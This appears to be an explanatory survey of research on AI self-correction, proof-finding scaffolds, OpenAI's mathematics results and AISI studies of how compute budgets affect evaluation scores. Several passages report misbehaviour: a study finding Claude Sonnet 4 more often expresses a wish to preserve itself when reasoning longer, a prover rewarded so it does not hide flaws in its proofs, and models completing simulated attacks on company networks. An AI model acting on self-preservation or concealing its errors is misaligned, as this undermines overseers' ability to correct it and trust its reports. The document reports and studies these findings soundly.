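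Planted errors probably make models look better at correction than they are. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model could solve, whereas a model's natural errors tend to occur on problems it finds hard. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors to the models as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them.

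Training on planted errors has given mixed results. Training on about 5,300 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot Tsui found by 76%, but *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that even a broad range of planted errors did not teach models to correct themselves. Kumar's results suggest this may be because practice on one set of mistakes does not carry over to the mistakes a model makes on its own.

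### How often a second look changes the answer

A chain of thought full of "wait" and "let me check" can look more self-critical than it is. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked each point where a model reached a possible answer and counted everything after the first one as reflection. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

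Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. These results help explain why models that checked their work less after reading Shakespeare's plays often lost only a few points of accuracy.

Examples with a lot of reflection were still useful for training. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first possible answer to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and better correction afterward accounted for 0.3.

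These results conflict less with the planted-error experiments than they seem to. If a model notices and fixes a slip before reaching any answer, Kang's method counts the fix as part of reaching the first answer. The planted errors test this kind of correction. The study does show that once a reasoning model has an answer, further checking seldom changes it.

Changing direction partway through its reasoning may not help a model either. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such changes were rare and that solutions containing one were generally less accurate. But a model may be more likely to change direction when it is already struggling with a problem, so this does not prove that the changes lowered accuracy.

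More recent models also differ widely. *AhaPro* (2026), published in November, tests them on 400 picture puzzles that stand for words or phrases, and compares the first answer in a model's reasoning with the last:

| Model | First answer | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
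| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 42.8% |

Revision more than tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The model never changed a right answer to a wrong one, but this is weak evidence that it avoids such errors, because at most 18 of its first answers were right. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored far higher overall but gained almost nothing from revision, because it corrected wrong answers and changed right ones to wrong at about the same rate.

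### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

More reasoning can make a model less accurate on some questions. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. One of their prompts mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. It often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers.

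The researchers either told the model how much to reason, or let it answer each question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. In the second test, with five irrelevant statements in the prompt, about 70% of DeepSeek-R1's shortest answers were correct, compared with about 30% of its longest. But a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. R1 showed no such decline when the researchers told it how much to reason, so its result is weaker evidence that longer reasoning does harm than that of Opus 4, which got worse in both tests.

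Longer reasoning caused different problems on other tasks. When predicting students' grades, some models shifted from sensible assumptions to plausible but irrelevant factors as they reasoned for longer. Giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this. On logic puzzles with many clues, most models did worst in their longest answers, but Opus 4 did better when the researchers asked it to reason for longer. On questions about safety-related attitudes, Claude Sonnet 4 more often expressed a wish to preserve itself when it reasoned for longer.

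These results don't show that long reasoning usually lowers accuracy. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, and OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the fruit questions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Feedback from a running program

A model can get more reliable feedback by turning part of its reasoning into a program and running it. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had five models translate logic puzzles and other reasoning problems into answer set programming, a language that can express rules with exceptions, such as that a bird flies unless there is evidence that it is a penguin. A separate program, the solver, then works out what follows from the rules. The model reads the solver's output and either accepts the result or rewrites the program.

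Without revisions, this system averaged 54.6% across the benchmarks, slightly more than the 51.3% the models scored by reasoning on their own. With revisions it reached 78.0%, after an average of about two rewrites. o4-mini improved most, from 36.6% to 82.3%. These gains are much larger than the 0.2 points Self-Refine added for GPT-4 in mathematics, although the tasks are different and GPT-4 had far less room to improve.

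The solver mostly helped with errors that stopped a program from running. On three sets of puzzles, revision reduced the number of programs with faulty syntax from 360 to 18. The number that ran but gave a wrong solution rose from 117 to 127, probably because some of the repaired programs gave wrong solutions. The solver can work out what the rules imply but cannot check whether they describe the puzzle correctly, so the model still has to judge that. Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3.

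Outside feedback can also spoil correct work. *ExeCRE* (2026), a study of programs that models write and then repair, describes a solution that passed all of a problem's official tests but failed another set of tests generated with the help of an unreliable reference program. One repair method that relied on generated tests did worse than leaving the original programs unchanged. ExeCRE's own method, which first estimates how reliable the tests are, avoided that loss.

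## Finding proofs by drafting, checking and revising

Someone has to read a proof written in ordinary language to find its errors, because nobody can run it like a program. Voting among many attempts doesn't help, because two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely match. In 2025, researchers found that models could do much of the reading themselves. By September 2026, AI systems had solved two problems, one open for about 80 years and the other for about 90.

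### Six steps to an olympiad proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two days and requires a full proof for each. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 problems, each inside a scaffold that prompts it in different roles. The models had no web search, code or other tools.

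1. The model drafts a proof. The prompt tells it to report a partial result rather than guess.
2. The model reviews its draft and improves it.
3. Acting as a verifier, the model checks the proof step by step and lists the problems, without trying to fix them.
4. The model can then review the list and delete false alarms.
5. The model revises the proof and returns to step 3.
6. The scaffold accepts a proof that passes the check five times, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious errors.

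Step 2 gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a second call to continue its work, because the model can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and nearly always used them all on the first draft.

The verifier classifies each problem it finds in a proof as either a critical error or a gap in justification. Concluding that A − C > B − D because A > B and C > D, for example, is a critical error. After a critical error, the verifier skips everything that depends on the faulty step. When it finds a gap, it assumes the claim is true and checks the rest, so one pass can find several unrelated problems.

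Repeating the check makes it much stricter. If the verifier misses a given flaw 30% of the time, and its misses are independent, all five checks miss it only 0.24% of the time. A flaw the model cannot detect could still pass every time. Huang and Yang did not measure how often this happens, but in their experience the verifier seldom missed critical errors.

| Model | Best of 32 attempts | With the six steps |
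|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

The scores for 32 attempts come from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions. The model picked its own best attempt and people graded it, so the baseline includes a good deal of parallel sampling. But Huang and Yang also ran their procedure several times per problem, and they did not equalize the compute used by the two approaches. MathArena later tested the method with Gemini on a university competition, where it scored 94.5% and Gemini alone scored 57.7%.

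These gains are far larger than those from early experiments on self-correction in mathematics. Most first drafts here were wrong, so there were many errors to fix and few correct proofs that revision could damage.

### Training a model to grade proofs

Huang and Yang relied on prompts alone, but DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes. Training for mathematics usually rewards a correct final answer, which a model can reach through faulty reasoning or luck. Models trained this way often approve proofs with obvious flaws.

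The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of them. A rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained a verifier to write a critique of each proof and predict its grade. The verifier's reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the true grade and $s'$ is the predicted grade.

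A verifier could earn that reward by predicting the right grade for a bad proof while citing errors that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which judges whether the errors in a critique exist and justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted grades stayed as accurate.

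The prover, the model that writes the proofs, was a poor judge of its own work. When asked for a proof and an assessment together, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers made honest assessment part of its reward:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the grade the prover gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the prover's self-assessment. With the highest rating, $m=1$, the formula gives these rewards:

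| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A prover gets the highest reward for finding and fixing the flaws in its proof before it answers. If it can't fix a flaw, it is rewarded more for reporting the flaw than for hiding it.

The prover and the verifier may still miss the same errors, because the prover starts each round of training as a copy of the verifier. The prover would then earn full marks for flawed proofs. The mathematicians' grades guard against this at the start. Later, as the proofs became harder to grade, the researchers had the verifier write many independent critiques of each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported error several times. A proof got the top grade only if these checks confirmed none of the reported errors. It got a lower grade if enough critiques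 agreed on that grade and passed the checks. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians.

The verifier was thus trained on errors that a single reading would miss. This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds, and its grades agreed well with experts' grades in quality checks. It would still miss an error that no copy of the model can detect.

The final model writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems, it starts by writing 64 proofs and checking each one 64 times, which produces 4,096 critiques before the first revision. It then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight critiques and writes a revised proof for every pair. This repeats until a proof passes all 64 checks, or for up to 16 rounds.

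Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real flaws in its own proof. These competitions took place before DeepSeek released the model, so it may have seen some of the solutions in training.

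### Reasoning, summarizing and starting again

A hard proof can require more reasoning than a model learned to do in training. Reinforcement learning usually sets a length limit and rewards only answers completed within it, so models learn to stop early. Training on much longer runs takes a lot of compute.

In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on stretches of 16,000 tokens, and it kept improving over runs up to 32 times as long. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of a paragraph or two, and discards the reasoning. It then starts again with only the problem and the summary. This is a form of compaction, applied to the model's own reasoning at regular intervals.

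One problem asks for distinct square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once and have the smallest possible sum. After one round, the model's summary said that the only solution found so far was 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784. The model began the next round by checking that claim. Across many problems, the model most often responded to the summary by checking it, and next most often by trying a different approach.

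In training, the model works on a problem for three rounds. The software picks two of the summaries from these rounds, has the model make eight attempts from each, and rewards correct answers. The software also saves summaries to use as starting points later in training, so the model can practice the late stages of a long run without first working through all the earlier ones.

The results below are for models of the same size. HMMT is a competition for school students, IMO-AnswerBench contains rewritten olympiad problems, and FrontierScience covers physics, chemistry and biology. In the last three rows, models could use up to 192,000 reasoning tokens on HMMT and 256,000 on the other two benchmarks.

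| Method | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, single answer | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a specialist in long reasoning, single answer | 62.5 | 53.8 | 25.7 |
| Original model with Reasoning Cache | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| Trained to revise its full previous answer | 61.3 | 52.2 | 33.5 |
| Trained with Reasoning Cache | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |

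At 512,000 tokens, the HMMT score reached nearly 70%. HMMT has only 30 problems, so the lead over the specialist model is about one problem. On another competition, AIME 2025, the specialist led by 81.3 to 74.9. Scores on science questions also rose, even though the training problems were all mathematical.

Summaries probably help in part by removing text that would distract the model. Without any training, models revised better from a summary than from the full previous answer, although very short summaries worked less well than longer ones. Summaries also reduce computation, since twelve rounds of 16,000 tokens need roughly a twelfth of the attention computation of one continuous text of 192,000 tokens.

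The method should work less well when a problem requires searching through many possibilities, because a short summary can't list everything the model has tried. Wu and colleagues also needed problems whose final answers software could check. They cite later work that used the same training to improve a small model's proofs.

### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge is 1 away from four others. With spacing 1/5, that number rises to twelve, because points three steps away in one direction and four in the other are also at distance 1 ($3^2+4^2=5^2$), and there are eight of them. By choosing the spacing well, Erdős made the number of pairs grow slightly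 faster than $n$, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta > 0$. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. A square grid corresponds to a number system in which each number has two whole-number coordinates. The model replaced this number system with ones that have many more coordinates and more elements of length 1, then projected the resulting grids onto the plane.

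OpenAI has published only part of how the proof was found. It came from a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős problems, without a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. OpenAI later wrote that it had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and that it paused access to the model after unwanted behavior in internal use. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, reports that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the presentation. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, outside experts have seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

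The model therefore did any checking and revising within its own reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* cites a chart from OpenAI in which the model solves the problem only about half the time, even with the largest token budget. At that rate, four independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of producing at least one proof.

The mathematicians who checked the proof attributed much of the success to patience and broad knowledge. Most people who worked on the problem had tried to prove the conjecture, not disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly considered a similar approach but dropped it because such attempts take a long time and often fail. Tim Gowers writes in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues that he was relieved the result was a counterexample, because a proof would probably have required a major new idea.

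### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it does not have to. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

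OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the company's work on the problem using an internal model that was still in training and significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, after hearing rumors that others had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI researchers set agents to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message others in the same group. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.

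The agents first succeeded on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that these flows can break down even without an outside force. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed those ideas to the other groups. Partway through, they switched the agents to a newer version of the model.

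A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. That is roughly 13 million tokens per agent, far more than the million-token windows of current public models. In its announcement, OpenAI does not explain how individual agents managed their context.

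OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

The proof also built on recent human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the outside force in their construction was not smooth enough for the prize problem. Tristan Buckmaster had been using AI on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw it.

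### What did the work

Longer runs, revision, parallel attempts and stronger models all contributed to these results, and only the smaller experiments partly separate their effects. On the 2025 olympiad, checking and revising did much better than choosing the best of 32 attempts by the same model. Wu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using equal numbers of reasoning tokens. On IMO-AnswerBench, a single run of 256,000 tokens with Reasoning Cache clearly beat a majority vote among 16 separate runs of 16,000 tokens each.

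Reasoning Cache was also tested on problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 separate attempts. With Reasoning Cache and 256,000 tokens per run, the original model solved 20% of these problems at least once in 16 runs, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. Sequential work can therefore solve some problems that repeated sampling is unlikely to solve.

Combining the methods also raised scores. Wu and colleagues ran their models in a smaller version of DeepSeek's loop, with eight initial solutions and repeated rounds of checking and revision. The original model scored 57.5% on HMMT in this loop, up from 39.8% for single answers. The trained model scored 65.8%, and 74.6% when it also used Reasoning Cache to write each solution. Every addition except the training used more computing, so these figures do not show which is the most efficient.

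The two research results seem to have required a stronger base model. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture needed no outside loop of drafting and checking. It may have learned to do, in one long chain of thought, some of the work that Huang and Yang's scaffold had to organize. But Understanding AI reports that the weaker GPT-5.5 also disproved the conjecture when a mathematician gave it a small hint, so part of the difficulty was knowing which approach to try, and making many attempts helps with that.

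The causes are hardest to separate in the Navier–Stokes case, because OpenAI changed the model during the run, added agents, shared ideas between groups and supplied the Euler result. OpenAI has not published a comparison with fewer agents or an older model. The researchers' decision to concentrate on this problem after the Euler result may also have mattered a great deal.

### Why mathematics suits this method

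Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a system that can recognize a correct proof can fail thousands of times and still succeed. Each attempt takes only computing time, with no laboratory work. The proof assistant Lean makes the final check close to certain, so mathematicians can be confident that a theorem is true without following all the work behind it, even when 10,000 agents produce more text than anyone can read.

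People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what they intended, as Quanta Magazine notes. The same limit applied to the solver for logic puzzles. For Navier–Stokes, this check was easier than usual because the prize has an official formulation, while most research questions are less precisely stated at the start.

Wu and colleagues write that a program can verify the answers to only a minority of the reasoning problems people care about. Programming comes close to mathematics in this respect, but tests can miss errors. In biology or medicine, an experiment can show that an idea is wrong, but it may take months and a model can't repeat it thousands of times. Law, history and public policy have no procedure that settles most disputes.

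DeepSeek's approach is a partial substitute for a formal checker, because it starts from experts' grades. It should transfer best to fields where experts mostly agree on what counts as an error. Where they disagree, the verifier would learn one group's judgment, and a model trained against it would learn to satisfy that judgment whether or not it was right. Experts disagree, for example, about what evidence would be enough to decide that an AI system is safe to release.

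## How test scores change with the computing budget

Companies and governments often use test scores to judge whether a model is dangerous, and those scores depend on how long the testers let the model work. Most tests stop each attempt at a fixed number of tokens, minutes or turns. When a model fails, the score alone doesn't show whether the task was too hard or the budget too small. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published several studies in 2026 on how much the budget affects scores.

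### Raising the budget on seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports how six models performed on five benchmarks with much larger computing budgets than usual. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. TerminalBench tests work on a computer's command line, SWE-Bench Pro tests changes to real software projects, and FrontierMath contains hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many academic fields, and HealthBench Hard scores replies in medical conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. The researchers also reused earlier AISI results, some of them from other models, on 71 short security challenges and on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

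On the five main benchmarks, the limit for each attempt was between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The limits in the security tests were 50 and 100 million. Tokens that a model reads count toward these limits as well as tokens it writes, so an agent uses up its budget much faster than it would through writing alone. The agent that repaired the median function would have used about 39,600 tokens by this count, although it wrote only 1,450.

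To let models use so many tokens, the scaffold compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens and accepted up to 999 answers per attempt. After each answer, it prompted the model to refine its work or try a substantially different approach. The attempt ended early if another model judged three answers in a row to be the same.

Every model made ten attempts at each task. In five of them, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned, and ended the attempt at the first fully correct answer. In the other five, the scaffold confirmed only that each answer had been saved.

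The researchers plotted the score against the number of tokens used, which AISI calls a capability curve. Let $s_i$ be the best score that attempt $i$ ever reaches, and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens it has used when it first gets there. Over $N$ attempts, the score at a budget of $t$ tokens is

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,[\kappa_i\le t]$$

The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task and succeeds in three of them, after 400,000 tokens, 2 million and 8 million. Its curve rises to 20%, 40% and then 60% at those points. A test that stopped at one million tokens would give a score of 20% and wouldn't show that the score was still rising. The curve can never fall, because each attempt is scored on its best answer so far, even if the model later replaces that answer with a worse one.

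### Where larger budgets help

For each benchmark, the researchers compared their own token limit with the limits other testers usually set. The last column, calculated from the other columns, shows the average score gain for each tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Limit in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
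| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two largest gains are averages over models that differed widely, with margins of plus or minus ten to eleven points. The FrontierMath test also had only 12 problems, so its gain is equivalent to solving between one and two more problems.

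The researchers count a model as having leveled off if its score near the budget limit is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. By this rule, all six models leveled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving when the budget ran out. The gain there also looks small, but the budget rose by only 37%.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post for general readers about the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This gives a very different impression of software tasks than the paper does, because the two start counting at different points. TerminalBench's time limits range from ten minutes to 3.3 hours, which McFadyen and colleagues converted to roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens. The paper counts only gains above that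 range, while the post starts counting near the bottom of it. For SWE-Bench Pro, the paper treats the whole span from 1 to 10 million tokens as within the usual range.

For TerminalBench, the post's starting point is probably closer to normal practice, because half of the tasks have a time limit of 15 minutes or less. The 25% seems to be a relative increase, not 25 percentage points. The post gives about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, which is close to the relative increase on FrontierMath, where the 11.7-point gain is 23% of the models' score at 1 million tokens.

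Scores on the security challenges kept rising throughout. All ten models tested on them were still improving at 50 million tokens. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, had found that about 8% of tasks fell only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. If that number is $b$, the success rate at a budget of $T$ tokens is roughly

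$$S(T)\approx S(T_0)+b\,\log_2\frac{T}{T_0}$$

Raising the budget from 2 million to 50 million tokens doubles it about 4.6 times. With $b=5$ points per doubling, this would add about 23 points, but adding another 23 would require a budget of more than a billion tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most when a task lets the model search, use tools and check its work. Models could run code on FrontierMath and the security challenges, while on HealthBench they could only write another reply. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't quite fit this explanation, since models gained almost 12 points there without tools.

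### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, succeeds more often on tasks that older models could sometimes do, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. A task counts toward a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes before it succeeds.

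A test with a single low token limit can make the three hard to tell apart. If an older model needs 3 million tokens for a task and a newer one needs 1.5 million, only the newer model can pass a test that stops at 2 million, and the older one will look incapable of the task.

The table shows the estimated difference between the oldest and the newest model on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Tokens written per success |
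|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Security challenges | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench Hard | +10 | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the security challenges, the gains in reach and reliability were largest on the harder tasks. Newer models might seem inefficient just because they attempt and solve harder problems, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only tasks that every model had solved, and got similar results. Despite these average gains, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks.

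### Answering again, with and without feedback

Allowing more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks. Each gain below is the difference between the score on the first answer and the best score after any number of answers.

| Benchmark | Model told if it was right | Model not told |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +25.2 | +9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +16.0 | +12.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | +15.7 | +12.7 |
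| TerminalBench | +12.4 | +8.4 |
| FrontierMath | +7.5 | +5.3 |

In a statistical test of whether attempts eventually succeeded, feedback made a clear difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. It seems to have helped by keeping models from settling on a wrong answer. Without feedback, 98% of attempts on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept giving the same answer. With feedback, models kept finding new correct answers for a dozen or more submissions. On FrontierMath, 90% of the total gain came from the first three submissions.

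The scoring makes it hard to tell whether the gains without feedback come from intrinsic self-correction. An attempt counted as solved if any of its answers was correct, so the model could not lose credit by changing a correct answer. The early experiments that Huang and colleagues criticized also kept the model from losing a correct answer. The 9.3-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam therefore shows that the model found more correct answers, but not that it knew which ones to keep.

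McFadyen and colleagues checked this by counting only the first or the last answer of each attempt without feedback. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not fall, because models that reached a working solution kept it. In a small pilot, having a language model pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

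### One long attempt or ten short ones

A budget of ten million tokens allows one long attempt or ten attempts of one million tokens each. If each short attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, at least one of the ten succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{10}$. For $p=0.1$, that is 65%. But if the task needs more than a million tokens, $p$ is zero, so adding more short attempts doesn't help.

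McFadyen and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total budget at which ten become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30M |
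| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10M |

Fresh starts helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, where a complete answer takes few tokens. Newer models benefited less. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long attempt, which suggests that they make better use of a long run.

Grading errors may explain part of the HealthBench gain. A cheap language model scored the answers, and its scores typically differed by about 0.24 from those of stronger graders, on a scale where 0.38 counted as solved. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions. They would in an average, but the best of ten noisy scores will tend to be one that was too high. Grading errors can't explain the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

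### Time horizons

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on time horizons, which measure the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains how the institute estimates them for its security challenges. It timed experts on more than a third of the challenges and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then used each model's results to estimate how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A common formula for a task that takes a person $h$ minutes is

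$$p(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log_2 h)}}$$

The number $a$ sets how well the model does on very short tasks, and $b$ sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length $h$ at which $p(h)=0.8$, so $\log_2 h=(a-\ln 4)/b$. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

A token limit shortens the estimated horizon because it mainly turns successes on long tasks into failures. In the later post, AISI compared how long tasks take people with the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete them. It used 78 of its own challenges and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Tasks that take people ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The post's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Token counts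 rise faster under this rule than in the measurements, so neither is precise.

The budget strongly affected the estimates. When AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and that of the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the direction of the change. The longest challenge takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million limit. In May, AISI wrote that without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The later estimates come from a statistical method that can still give an answer in such cases, but the answer then depends heavily on the method's assumptions.

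Progress also looks faster at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February, AISI used the lower budget to estimate that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that growth rate were 60% higher, horizons would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the 60% comparison.

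AISI kept the low limit for its long-running series so that it could compare new and old models under the same conditions. This is sensible for measuring a trend, but it understates the latest models' abilities.

### Simulated company networks

AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack without help. In March 2026, it reported on seven models and two ranges, and none of the models had finished either one. The results since then are:

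| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
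| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

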